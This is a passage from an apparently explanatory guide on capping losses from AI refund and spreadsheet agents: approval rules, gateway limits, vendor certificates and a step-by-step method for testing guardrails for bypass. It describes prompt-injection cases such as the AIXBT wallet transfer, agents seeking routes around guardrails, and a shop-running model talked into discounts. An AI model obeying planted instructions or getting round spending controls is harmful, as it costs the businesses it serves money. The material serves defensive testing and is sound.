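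A valid mandate or token doesn't prove the purchase was a good choice, as the *Whispers of Wealth* experiment showed. An intent mandate for a hoverboard under $400 would permit a bad hoverboard at $399. These protocols are designed for purchases, so they do little for an agent that issues refunds or fills in a spreadsheet that staff later export to the bank.

### Permissions in Google Sheets

Google can restrict edits to a spreadsheet even if Civic's rules fail. According to Google's developer reference page *Class ProtectedRange*, a protected range can have a list of people who may edit it. A range can instead be warning-only, which lets anyone who can edit the file override the warning by confirming the change. If a program later switches that range to full protection without naming editors, Google lets everyone who can edit the file edit the range, so it would appear protected but restrict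 none of them.

Google's *Protect, hide, and edit sheets* warns that protection "shouldn't be used as a security measure", because people can copy and export a protected spreadsheet. This matters most when the spreadsheet contains secrets. Protection can still stop an agent from changing an account number in the original file if the agent isn't a permitted editor.

If the agent connects through the finance clerk's Google account, it can edit whatever the clerk can edit. The company should instead give the agent its own account, with permission to edit the invoice spreadsheet but only to view the separate file of suppliers' bank details. View-only access to a whole file is easier to check than a set of protected cells. Anyone who manages sharing on the bank details file can change the agent's access to it.

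### What the approver needs to see

A human approver can judge things that a fixed limit can't, such as whether the customer's story is believable. In the Portia AI example, the person who approves the refund also sees a language model's assessment.

Stripe mentions that this agent refunds the customer's most recent payment. Suppose a customer bought a hoverboard on Monday and a $30 helmet on Tuesday, then complained about the hoverboard. The agent might correctly conclude that the customer is owed a refund for the hoverboard, but then refund the helmet. An approver who read only the agent's assessment could easily miss the mistake.

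The approval screen should therefore show facts from outside the agent:

| What to show | Where it should come from | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The original payment, or the supplier's bank details on file | A new account number for an old supplier |
| Amount and order | Stripe's record of the payment and earlier refunds | A refund for the helmet instead of the hoverboard |
| Reason | The customer's own words, beside the refund policy | A claim made after the refund period |
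| Source of the request | The original email and sender's address | Ten refunds prompted by one email |

Ordinary software should fetch these facts, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction may also write a convincing explanation. Stripe lets an agent's software attach a justification to an approval request. The justification is useful background, but the reviewer shouldn't treat it as evidence that the customer is owed money.

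An approver also becomes less reliable when almost every request is legitimate. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in images of cluttered objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a refund request is a different task, so these rates don't carry over directly. Still, fraudulent requests may be much rarer than 1%, and an approver who has just approved 300 requests in a row probably isn't reading closely.

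People also seem to stop approving individual actions as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for experienced users. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some had switched from approving each step to watching for problems. This approach can work for code, which a programmer can often undo, but a payment may already have gone through by the time someone interrupts it.

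A deployer can reduce the number of approvals by requiring them only for refunds above a set amount. If an agent makes 200 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. If only one refund in ten exceeds $100, reviewing just those takes 40 minutes. An attacker may keep each refund at $99 to avoid review, so the deployer also needs to limit the number of refunds.

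### The largest loss with and without the gateway

The business described earlier has $400,000 in refundable card payments. Under the gateway limits of $200 a refund and 10 refunds an hour, its agent can refund at most $120,000 between Friday evening and Monday morning. If the gateway fails and lets every call through, the agent can refund the whole $400,000.

Suppose the deployer also gives the agent a restricted, agent-tagged key and adds one Stripe rule. It requires approval for a refund above $100 or for any refund after the first 40 in a day. The weekend covers parts of four calendar days, so if Stripe resets the count at midnight, the most the agent can refund without approval is

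$100 × 40 × 4 = $16,000.

| Limits in force | Gateway working | Gateway failed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gateway only | $120,000 | $400,000 |
| Gateway and Stripe's approval rule | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both, with a firm $5,000 balance | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Once Stripe's rule is in place, it limits the maximum loss even if the gateway fails. It also does so if an attacker takes over the gateway, because the stolen key is still subject to the rule. A stricter limit in the gateway can lower the maximum further while the gateway works. For example, a $50 cap would reduce it to $8,000.

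The last row applies only if the provider declines refunds the balance can't cover and no new sales refill the account. With Stripe, the other $11,000 in refunds might remain pending over the weekend or leave the business with a negative balance.

The table also assumes that reviewers reject every bad refund and that the agent has no other credential. If the agent finds an old secret key that isn't subject to the approval rule, the maximum returns to $400,000.

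### Two losses from 2025

In March 2025, AIXBT, an AI agent that posts about cryptocurrency and had its own wallet, sent an attacker 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000. The agent's maintainer said the attacker had accessed its control dashboard and queued two malicious replies that led the agent to make the transfer. An injection filter on public messages wouldn't have helped, because the instructions came through a channel the agent trusted.

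A smaller wallet balance would have limited this loss whatever the agent did. Requiring a second person's approval could have prevented it, provided the attacker couldn't also grant that approval from the dashboard. A cap at a separate gateway might have worked too, but only if the dashboard didn't control the cap. Cryptocurrency transfers generally can't be reversed, so the check had to come before the payment.

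The other loss was much smaller and involved no break-in. *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. Staff talked the model into giving them discount codes and some free items. The model also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money.

A rule requiring approval above $100 would probably have missed most of these sales, because each was small. A low balance would have limited the total loss but left the prices wrong. The best control would have been a minimum price for each product, based on its cost, and a limit on discounts. Civic's Stripe connector offers a minimum unit price and caps on coupons, but Stripe's approval rules cover neither. In a shop like this one, Civic's connector would have been more useful than Stripe's own controls, provided someone had entered sensible minimum prices.

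### What middleware adds

Middleware can apply finer rules than most services offer. A restricted Stripe key either lets an agent create coupons or doesn't, but Civic can limit the coupons to 20% off. Google can let an agent edit a range of spreadsheet cells, and Civic can restrict it to filling the empty ones. These rules make an agent more useful because the deployer doesn't have to choose between full access to an operation and none.

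A gateway can also give an agent fewer permissions than the employee it works for. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain that Cloudflare's agents use the employee's own access, but WriteGuard stops them from merging code, which the engineer can still do. This avoids creating separate accounts and permissions for every agent, although a separate account is still safer for an agent that handles money unattended.

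The strongest argument for middleware is that it lets a company manage many services in one place. Cloudflare's internal portal connected 13 MCP servers in April and now connects 27. Roe-Meschke and Johnson argue that building the same controls into each server would take more work and produce inconsistent results. A finance department that uses Stripe, PayPal, Google Sheets and email has the same problem on a smaller scale, because each service has its own permissions and some have no approval rules or spending limits for agents.

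Service-side limits don't remove the need to check what the agent reads. Google tells developers who use its Workspace MCP servers that they must screen prompts and responses for malicious content, with its Model Armor service or their own solution. A gateway is a reasonable place to do that and to check refunds against the order database, which MintMCP's functions could do.

The deployer can base the limits at Stripe or the bank on the largest loss it could afford and change them rarely, while fitting the gateway's limits to the task and adjusting them more freely. During a product recall, for example, staff might raise the gateway's refund cap from $50 to $90 for a week. If they typed $9,000 by mistake, Stripe would still hold any refund above $100 for approval.

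## What a vendor's certificates, documents and track record prove

A deployer can read Stripe's approval rules in its own Dashboard, but it can't inspect the code behind a hosted gateway's rules, because that code runs on the vendor's servers. Vendors usually offer certificates and documentation instead. The most commonly requested certificate is a SOC 2 report, and Civic has one that covers its gateway. The report is useful evidence about how Civic looks after customers' credentials, but weak evidence that its refund cap works.

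### What a SOC 2 report covers

In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) to examine a service company's controls, the routines that keep its systems safe and working. Examples include cancelling a former employee's passwords and having a second engineer review each code change.

A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period, often six months or a year. Suppose a gateway vendor has a rule that people who leave the company lose access to stored credentials within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor checks that the procedure exists and makes sense. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also take a sample of people who left during the period and check when each lost access.

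Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add any of the other four criteria.

| Criterion | What it concerns | Example at a gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protection against unauthorised access | Can a former employee still reach customers' Stripe keys? |
| Availability | Running when the company has promised to | How soon does the gateway recover from an outage? |
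| Processing integrity | Complete, accurate, timely and authorised processing | Does a $200 cap stop a $201 refund? |
| Confidentiality | Protection of information the company agreed to keep confidential | Does the vendor delete logs of supplier prices on time? |
| Privacy | Handling of personal information | What does the vendor do with shoppers' names and emails? |

Two companies with SOC 2 reports may therefore have had very different audits. Prog Leasing (2025), a lease-to-own company, chose an audit of all five criteria over a year. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software, chose an audit of security alone, also over a year. Automation Consultants' *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2025) covers security over six months.

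Processing integrity comes closest to telling a guardrail buyer whether the filter does what the vendor claims. Even then, the auditor tests the controls the company has listed, which might include a record showing that engineers tested the refund cap before each release. The auditor wouldn't necessarily try to get a forbidden refund past the cap, and couldn't tell a particular shop whether $200 was the right limit.

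### What Civic's auditors examined

Civic first announced a Type 1 report on the security, availability and confidentiality of Civic Auth, a login product, so it was of little use to someone buying the gateway. The Type 2 report from 2026 is more relevant because, according to Civic's *Compliance reads as capability here*, it covers both Civic Auth and Civic Hub, the gateway with the guardrails, on the same three criteria.

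This report is relevant to thefts like the one that hit Drift's customers, in which attackers took credentials that a vendor had stored. According to Civic, the auditors tested its access controls, monitoring and incident response throughout the audit period. That makes careless handling of a stored Stripe key less likely, though no audit can rule out a breach. But neither report covers processing integrity. Some security controls, such as reviews of code changes, may indirectly help the refund cap work, but a buyer shouldn't treat Civic's SOC 2 reports as a test of the cap.

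Civic provides the reports on request. Vendors commonly restrict them, and Discourse limits its own to customers and others who know the service well enough. A buyer should ask for the full Type 2 report and check several things in it:

- The period. Civic's compliance page gives no start or end date. According to a notice in the Automation Consultants report, a company may display the AICPA's logo for twelve months after the date of its report, so a logo can outlast the audited period by a year or more.
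- The system description. If it doesn't mention guardrails, the auditor may not have looked at them at all.
- The exceptions, which are cases where a control failed the auditor's test. A company can still receive a report when there are some.
- The controls that the customer has to operate. A missing one on the customer's side can undo a good one on Civic's.
- The auditor's name, which Civic's page omits.

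The auditor's name matters because audits vary in quality. The security executive Lenny Zeltser argues in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that auditing firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened SOC 2's credibility. KPMG's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide to reading SOC 2 reports critically, describes the spread of software that automatically collects audit evidence from a company's cloud services, and considers it an asset for companies preparing for an audit. Such software can show that a setting was on every day of the year, which is better evidence than a screenshot, but the auditor still has to judge whether it was the right setting.

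Civic Hub has also passed Google's Cloud Application Security Assessment at Tier 2. An authorised laboratory reviewed the source code, tested the running application, and found no high-risk vulnerabilities. The assessment covered logins, access controls, encryption, data handling and the interfaces other programs use to call Civic. It is better evidence of the soundness of the gateway's own software than a SOC 2 report, because testers looked for faults in that software. However, Civic's account of the assessment doesn't mention refund limits or prompt injection.

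### ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1

ISO/IEC 42001 is a newer international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. Accredited bodies certify companies against it. Zeltser points out that it covers the management system, not the behaviour of any agent. A certified vendor should have someone responsible for deciding how its prompt-injection filter is tested, but the filter could still miss half of all attacks.

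AIUC-1 comes closer to a test of behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. It has more than 50 controls in six areas. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, its security section involves adversarial testing, access controls, monitoring, and safeguards against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions).

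AIUC runs the technical tests itself every quarter, and outside auditors examine the rest once a year. One of these auditors, BSI, describes its part as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore based partly on attacks against a working agent and partly on paperwork. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society areas.

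AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which of its products to submit, with which tools and data. This could easily mislead a buyer of middleware. Civic, for example, has a chat assistant that configures guardrails. If a vendor got an assistant like that certified, a buyer might assume the certificate covered the refund rules too.

AIUC also has a financial interest in the result. It writes the framework, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. That is reasonable, but it applies only to agents that AIUC insures, and only up to the sum insured.

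For a deployer that buys a complete refund agent, a recent AIUC-1 certificate naming that agent, its model and its tools would be better evidence than a SOC 2 report. The certificate would be much weaker evidence for a deployer that combines its own agent with a separate gateway, because AIUC would not have tested that combination against attacks. Civic's compliance page lists neither AIUC-1 nor ISO/IEC 42001.

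### Where Civic's documentation and contract disagree

A buyer who can't see the software has to rely on the vendor's description of it, and Civic's descriptions conflict in several places. A few of the conflicts may reflect changes to the product, because the contract terms date from August 2026 and the documentation pages are older, some from 2025.

| In the documentation | In the terms | Can both be true? |
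|---|---|---|
| Civic logs the tool name of every call | Civic can't see which tools an agent invokes within a service | Only if "see" has a narrow meaning |
| Administrators can revoke access instantly | Civic can't emergency-stop an active agent session | Yes, because revocation stops the calls but not the agent |
| Civic stores conversation history to improve the product | Civic doesn't process conversations between customers and their agents | Perhaps, if the history comes from Civic's own chat assistant |
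| Civic Chat is the customer's control plane | A "chatbot" is among the features that may be experimental | Only if the "chatbot" is something else |

The conflict over logging matters most, because a deployer needs the log to find out what happened after a bad refund. Taken literally, the disclaimer can't be right. Every MCP tool call contains the tool's name, and the gateway has to read that name to apply a rule to `create_refund`. The disclaimer also contradicts Civic's statement in the same clause that it logs the requests and responses that pass through its gateway, since those requests contain the names.

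Three explanations could reconcile the two. Civic may mean that its software records tool names but its staff don't watch them. It may mean what happens inside a service after a call arrives, since one tool can set off several operations there. Or its lawyers may have wanted to stop a customer from arguing that Civic saw 200 refunds go through and should have stepped in. The last seems most likely, and it fits the rest of the section, which makes the customer responsible for detecting incidents.

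The documentation is therefore probably right about what the log contains, and a buyer can check by making one call and reading the log entry. But a customer who later finds an entry missing may struggle to hold Civic to its documentation. A buyer that depends on the log should ask Civic to specify the log's fields and retention period in the contract.

Civic also limits each export of the log to 5,000 lines. A refund agent that makes three Stripe calls for each of 10 refunds an hour produces 720 lines a day, or 5,040 a week, so a single weekly export would leave out 40 lines. The entries include parameters and responses, which helps in an investigation but means the log contains customers' data. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, which summarises a guide to securing MCP, recommends logging identifiers instead of sensitive content.

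Civic opens its documentation by asking whether a customer can prove that its agent read only the email it was supposed to. Civic's log can show which messages the agent read through the gateway, but not whether it read others by another route.

Civic may not guarantee that Civic Chat will be working when a deployer needs it to stop a misbehaving agent. Civic insists that the chat isn't a demo, but its terms list a "chatbot" among the features it may offer as experimental. It excludes experimental features from its uptime guarantees and warns customers not to use them with production data unless it has agreed in writing. Those terms would apply to Civic Chat if it is the chatbot they mention. Administrators can also revoke access through Civic's ordinary web interface, so a deployer should make sure staff know how to do it there.

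Civic's marketing also conflicts with its documentation. Civic claims on its guardrails product page that it redacts personal data by default, but according to its documentation, an administrator has to enable redaction. A buyer who believed the product page could send customers' phone numbers to the agent for months without realising it.

### What the rule counts are worth

In June 2026, Civic still claimed more rules on its Stripe and Google Sheets pages than it listed there, though it may have corrected the pages since. On the Stripe page, Civic claims rules on ten operations but lists them on 14, possibly because it counted only the operations with a block for non-administrators, of which there are exactly ten. The nine rules missing from the Google Sheets page are harder to explain. They may exist in the product but not in the documentation, or Civic may have withdrawn them. For all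 connectors together, Civic gives a total of 1,000 rules in its documentation and "968+" in its catalogue of example agents, a difference probably due to rounding.

The 14 "universal" guardrails on Civic's overview page amount to fewer separate protections than the number suggests:

- Six are distinct checks. They look for personal data, card numbers and prompt injection, once in requests and once in responses.
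- Five repeat part of the personal data checks, such as the filter that redacts only email addresses. They are useful when the broad filter would remove too much.
- Three only reshape data. Two of these can also protect data by dropping fields, but converting a reply from JSON to CSV protects nothing.

A buyer gains little from comparing vendors' rule counts. Only two of Civic's 23 listed rules apply to Stripe refunds (`create_refund`). A competitor with ten rules in all could offer better protection if one of them capped the total refunded per day.

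It would be more useful to find out what the gateway does when a connector gains a new tool. The Center for Internet Security recommends that companies keep a record of what each server can do, watch for changes, and deny new capabilities by default. In an older documentation page, Civic says that it reviews the security of every server in its directory and assesses updates before deploying them. That should help against malicious updates, but a deployer may not want its agent to have even a harmless new tool, and Civic doesn't say there whether such a tool stays off until the deployer approves it. The heading on the Stripe page gives the number of tools as 23, but the page lists 25, which suggests that the connector has gained tools since the heading was written.

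### Whether Civic still sells the gateway

Civic was founded in 2015, but its guardrails are much newer, and the company has since changed direction. As of November 2026, its website index, Civic's *Bryn*, describes Civic as the maker of Bryn, an agent for sales and marketing teams. Bryn identifies companies that visit a customer's website and runs follow-up the customer has approved. Every product page in the index is about Bryn, and none offers the gateway.

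Civic's chief executive, Chris Hart, explains the change in *Why We Narrowed*. The company used to take on identity, blockchain and workflow projects, and has now chosen to do one job completely. Hart writes that this meant turning down paying customers and dropping most of the roadmap. He doesn't mention the gateway, but he argues that a general platform leaves the buyer to configure it and decide what a good result looks like. That also describes guardrails, where the deployer has to choose every cap and test every rule.

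Other evidence suggests that the gateway is still running. Civic's terms of August 2026 cover it in their first section and describe Bryn as a separate product. The compliance page still lists the gateway's certificates. Civic also says there that a second Type 2 audit period has begun and now includes Bryn, but doesn't state outright that the gateway remains in scope. None of these pages announces an end to the gateway or confirms that new customers can still buy it, so a buyer has to ask Civic.

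If the vendor loses interest in the product, that can matter well before it closes, because somebody has to update the rules whenever a connector's tools change. A buyer should ask who maintains the Stripe connector, when they last changed it, and how much notice Civic would give before shutting the gateway down.

A shutdown would at least be obvious, because refunds through the gateway would stop. The danger is that staff with customers waiting might give the agent a Stripe key directly. A deployer should keep a written copy of its rules outside Civic so that it can set them up with another vendor, and should decide in advance who will issue refunds by hand until the new setup works.

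### Which evidence to ask for

Here is the evidence a buyer can use to judge whether the gateway will stop a bad refund, ranked roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What Civic offers |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Which features to ask about | Claims on its website, such as blocking every violation |
| Attestation, such as SOC 2 | That an auditor examined the vendor's listed controls | A Type 2 report on the gateway, on request |
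| Penetration test summary | That testers looked for weaknesses within a given scope | A claim of regular testing, and the Google assessment |
| Published miss rates | How often a filter let test attacks through | None on its guardrail pages |
| Source code | How a rule treats an unusual request | An earlier version described as open source |
| Independent test of the buyer's own configuration | Whether forbidden refunds get past the rules the buyer will use | None on its guardrail or compliance pages |

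A penetration test summary may leave out what the testers found. Salesforce's *Vulnerability/Penetration Report Summary* (2025), which covers one of its AI sales products, lists the tests and their scope but not the findings. Companies have good reason not to publish security flaws they haven't fixed, but a buyer can ask, under a confidentiality agreement, how many serious flaws the testers found and whether the vendor has fixed them. The buyer should also ask whether the testers tried to get past the guardrails or only tried to break into the website.

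Miss rates matter most for injection filters. Civic says its request filter catches attempts to override instructions, change the model's role or hide commands in encoded text, and that it is based on the 2025 prompt injection entry from OWASP, a security foundation. That entry describes the risk, so basing a filter on it shows which attacks Civic had in mind but not how many the filter stops. A useful miss rate would come with the false alarm rate and a description of the attacks.

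Source code is more informative for fixed rules. An engineer could read it and find out in minutes whether the refund cap rejects a request with no amount, which Civic's documentation leaves unclear. *Civic Nexus*, a directory's copy of Civic's documentation, lists the Guardrail Proxy as an open-source project. According to Civic's *Guardrail Proxy*, that project has since become a core feature of the product. The public code may therefore differ from what runs on Civic's servers, so reading it can't settle how the hosted cap behaves today.

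An independent test of the buyer's own setup is the strongest evidence about refunds because it includes the rules, agent and permissions that the buyer will use. It can't replace everything else on the list, because a tester who sends 500 forbidden refunds through the gateway won't learn whether a Civic employee could copy the Stripe key. The SOC 2 report bears on that. The test results also go out of date when the model, the connector or the rules change.

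Before paying for such a test, a buyer can ask for a short demonstration. An essay in Civic's website index recommends that buyers of sales agents ask to see an account the agent wasn't allowed to touch, the rule that blocked it, and the record. For the gateway, Civic could similarly attempt a refund above the cap, show the rule that stopped it, and then open the log entry and the Stripe account to confirm that no money moved. The buyer should choose the refund, and one with the amount left out would be a good choice. Civic offered a 14-day free trial of the gateway in spring 2026. If that offer still stands, a buyer can repeat the demonstration on its own before signing anything.

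## How to test a guardrail for bypass

A deployer can test its own gateway with simulated payments and a copied spreadsheet. The tester tries to cause each payment or edit that the rules should prevent, then looks in Stripe or the spreadsheet to see whether it happened. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Write each forbidden outcome as a change in Stripe's records or the spreadsheet.
2. List every tool that could cause it.
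3. Set the tools against the rules in a table and mark the empty cells.
4. Try values below, at and above each limit, with parameters missing and in other currencies.
5. Try sequences of permitted calls that add up to a forbidden total.
6. Cut off or slow down the guardrail.
7. Repeat the tests after every change of tool, model or rule.

### Get written permission first

A customer who tries to get past a vendor's controls may breach the vendor's contract, even when testing on their own account. Civic's customer agreement (2025) forbids customers to "circumvent mechanisms in the Service intended to limit your use". It also bans using the service for "competitive analysis" and reverse engineering it, including trying to work out its algorithms.

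It is unclear whether the ban on circumvention covers guardrails. The phrase "your use" suggests that the ban covers limits Civic places on the customer, such as those of a subscription plan, and not the refund cap that the customer sets for its own agent. But Civic (2026) also uses "circumvention" for guardrails in its product terms. The same terms make customers responsible for testing their agents with non-production data before using sensitive data. So Civic expects some testing but doesn't specify how far a tester may go.

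Sending thousands of slightly different messages to find out how the injection filter classifies them might count as reverse engineering, but requesting a $200.01 refund to check a $200 cap hardly does. A buyer who tests two gateways side by side could also violate Civic's ban on competitive analysis, although Civic probably wrote it for rival vendors.

The deployer should therefore get Civic's written consent, specifying the testers, accounts, dates, kinds of test, maximum number of requests and whether the deployer may tell others about any flaws. Civic counts a customer's consultants and contractors as users, so hired testers are probably acceptable, but it's safer to name them. Civic can end the agreement at any time without a reason, so the deployer should get this consent before its refunds depend on the gateway.

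### Sandboxes and copied spreadsheets

Stripe's sandboxes are isolated test environments with their own API keys and simulated payments, customers and refunds. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, a sandbox key can't reach real payments. Stripe also doesn't email customers from a sandbox by default.

Many accounts still have an older test mode that shares some settings with the live account, so a tester who changes a setting there may also change it for real customers. A general sandbox is the better choice because its settings are separate. Stripe's *Sandboxes* explains that a business can invite an outside tester to a sandbox without giving them access to live data.

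Civic doesn't mention sandboxes on its Stripe page, so the deployer has to ask whether the connector accepts a sandbox key. If it doesn't, the deployer can test with small real payments by setting the refund cap to $2, buying something from itself for $5 with a company card, and trying to refund $2.01. If the refund gets through, the money returns to the company's own card. Somebody must then set the cap back to $200 and check that the change took effect.

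For Google Sheets, the tester should copy the payment spreadsheet, replace the real account numbers with invented ones, and check that no formula or script in the copy still refers to a live file. The agent should connect through a Google account that can open only the copy. Because the copy has its own ID, a Civic rule that protects the original by ID won't protect the copy until the tester adds the new ID to the rule.

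Limits at Stripe or Google can hide a faulty gateway rule. If Stripe holds every refund above $100 for approval, a $201 refund won't go through even if Civic's cap is broken. The tester should switch off Stripe's approval rules and Google's protected ranges in the test copies, test the gateway alone, then repeat the tests with them back on. If the sandbox doesn't support Stripe's approval rules, the deployer has to test those separately.

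### Forbidden outcomes and empty cells

The rule "The agent must respect the refund policy" is hard to test because people can disagree about whether the agent followed it. It is much easier to test whether Stripe shows more than $200 refunded to one customer in a day without a person's approval. For a supplier spreadsheet, a forbidden outcome might be an existing account number that differs from the one in a saved copy.

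*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also starts by turning policies into requirements, and recommends stating who the attacker is and what the test assumes. For example, a refund agent might have to withstand attacks from a customer who can email it but has no login. It would need different tests for an employee who can edit its configuration.

The next step is to list every tool that could cause the outcome the deployer wants to prevent, including tools with harmless-sounding names. For example, the deployer might want to stop any customer from receiving more than $200 a day in refunds, discounts or cancelled charges without approval. The table compares some of the tools on Civic's Stripe page with the rules listed there.

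| Tool | Who may call it | Limit on one call | Limit on the daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `create_refund` | Administrators | Maximum amount | Empty |
| `create_coupon` | Administrators | Maximum amount and percentage | Empty |
| `create_price` | Administrators | Minimum and maximum unit price | Empty |
| `create_payment_link` | Administrators | Maximum quantity | Empty |
| `create_invoice_item` | Administrators | Empty | Empty |
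| `update_subscription` | Administrators | Empty | Empty |
| `cancel_subscription` | Administrators | Empty | Empty |
| `update_dispute` | Empty | Empty | Empty |

The last column is empty for every tool, so the deployer knows before testing that these rules can't enforce a daily total. One short test will confirm this, and adding a limit somewhere else is then more useful than further testing.

Eleven of the connector's 25 tools have no rule of their own. Ten only read data, but the other, `update_dispute`, sends evidence to contest a customer's claim that a payment was wrong. When a customer disputes a payment, Stripe takes the amount and a fee from the business's balance, and the business could lose its chance of getting the money back if the agent sends weak evidence. A deployer whose agent doesn't handle disputes can leave this tool out of the toolkit.

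An empty cell means that Civic lists no specific rule for that case, though a general guardrail or a custom rule may still cover it. The tester should add any such guardrails and rules to the table before drawing conclusions. Each route outside the gateway, such as a script with a Stripe key, also needs its own row, and Civic's columns will all be empty in that row.

Comments in a spreadsheet are easy to overlook. Civic's Google Sheets connector lets an agent write comments, and a clerk might act on one that gives a "new" account number for a supplier. The agent can also resolve a colleague's comment, which could hide a warning not to pay an invoice yet. Civic lists a rule that lets only a comment's author resolve it. Its rules for writing comments cover web links, length and protected spreadsheets, so they would allow a comment containing an account number unless the deployer protects the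 whole spreadsheet.

### Testing a $200 refund cap

The tester should first send calls to the gateway from a script, without a language model. A model might change the amount of a $5,000 refund or refuse to make it, so the cap would seem to work even though it was never tested. The script should use the same gateway address and permissions as the agent.

Civic's Stripe page doesn't list the parameters of `create_refund`, but the tester can get them from the gateway's tool list. The tester should try each parameter with its value present, missing and in the wrong format.

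For the main tests, the script creates a new $1,000 payment for each row below, using one of Stripe's test cards. Stripe warns that one test can affect later tests on the same card, so independent tests should use different cards.

| Refund request | What Stripe should show |
|---|---|
| $199.99 | A refund of $199.99 |
| $200.00 | A refund of $200.00, if the policy allows exactly $200 |
| $200.01 | No refund |
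| No amount | No refund |
| Just below the limit on a payment in yen | A refund of that amount |
| Just above the limit on a payment in yen | No refund |
| $50, requested by someone who isn't an administrator | No refund |
| Five requests of $200 on one payment | No more than the daily limit |

The tester should also send the request without an amount, which means a full refund, for a $1,000 payment with $850 already refunded. Only $150 remains, so a rule that looks up the balance would allow the refund, while a rule that rejects any request without an amount would block it. Both outcomes are safe, but the deployer should decide in advance which it wants. The tester should repeat the yen rows for every other currency the business accepts.

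The tester should repeat each blocked request with the cap switched off, because a refund can fail for other reasons. For example, Stripe will reject it if the script has the wrong payment ID. If the $200.01 refund goes through with the cap off, the cap stopped it before.

A fixed rule passes the test only if it blocks every forbidden request. If a $200 refund limit lets through one refund of $200.01, the rule has a defect, even if it blocked 999 other requests. A 99.9% block rate means little because an attacker can repeat the request that works as often as they like.

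### Judge the result by Stripe's records

The gateway's log records what the gateway did, but Stripe carries out the refunds. After each test, the script should list Stripe's refunds on the test payment and compare them with the log.

| Gateway's log | Stripe's records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | No refund | The rule worked |
| Blocked | Refund | The gateway blocked only the reply, or another request got through |
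| Allowed | Refund | The rule let the request through |
| Allowed | No refund | Stripe refused a request that the gateway had let through |
| No entry | Refund | The request took another route |

If the gateway allows a forbidden request and Stripe rejects it, the gateway has still failed the test. A pending refund also counts as a refund.

Stripe warns against using search to check recent changes, because new records may not appear in the results straight away. A tester who searched too early could conclude that the cap had blocked a refund when it hadn't. It's safer to retrieve the refund by its ID or list the payment's refunds.

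In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga recommends that investigators treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and rely on the log of the system that received the request. His company sells security services, but the advice is sound for any test of a financial agent.

For a spreadsheet, the script can save every cell and comment before the test and compare them afterwards. Any change outside the rows the agent was supposed to add is a failure.

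### Sequences of permitted calls

A series of tool calls can be harmful even when each call passes its own check. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists unsafe chaining of legitimate tools as a form of tool misuse.

Testing every sequence of tool calls quickly becomes impractical. Civic's Stripe connector has 12 tools that change something, which gives 144 ordered pairs and 1,728 sequences of three, even before varying the amounts. A better approach is to start from a forbidden outcome and look for the fewest permitted calls that could cause it. To change a supplier's account number, an agent might clear the cell and then fill it. To give a discount, it might create a low price and then a payment link that uses it.

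Limits on totals need extra tests because the gateway has to remember earlier calls:

- Split the refunds between two connections, and then between two agents or toolkits. If each has its own counter, the true limit is higher than the deployer thinks.
- Send some refunds just before the counter resets and some just after.
- Send two refunds at the same moment when only one fits within the limit. If the gateway checks both before it updates the total, it may allow both.

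The last test depends on timing, so a defective guardrail can pass it by chance. The tester should run it many times, and a single failure is enough to show a defect.

### Cutting off or slowing the guardrail

A deployer can't switch off part of Civic's hosted service and mustn't try to overload it, but can ask Civic to simulate a failed check in a test account. A deployer that runs its own gateway can stop the checking service directly.

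While the check is down, the tester should request one refund the rule would normally allow and one it would block. If the gateway fails closed, neither refund will appear in Stripe. The tester should then slow the check until it times out, and look at Stripe again several minutes later, because a request might go through after the agent has stopped waiting for it. Once the guardrail recovers, the tester should look for duplicate refunds caused by retries.

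The deployer can also block the agent's connection to the gateway, this time with the language model running. A well-isolated agent will then be unable to make refunds. If a refund still appears in Stripe, the agent has found another route.

A decoy can reveal an agent that looks for a way around the guardrail. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, three US agencies recommended this method in October 2026 for detecting agents that gain access beyond their limits. A deployer could put a spare sandbox key in a configuration file on the test machine. Any request made with that key would show that the agent had found it and used it without permission.

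### What 300 clean trials prove

An injection detector will miss some attacks, so the deployer needs to know how many. Even if a tester finds no misses, the true rate could be above zero. Let p be the miss rate and n the number of independent trials. The probability that the detector catches every attack is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

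n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

| Trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

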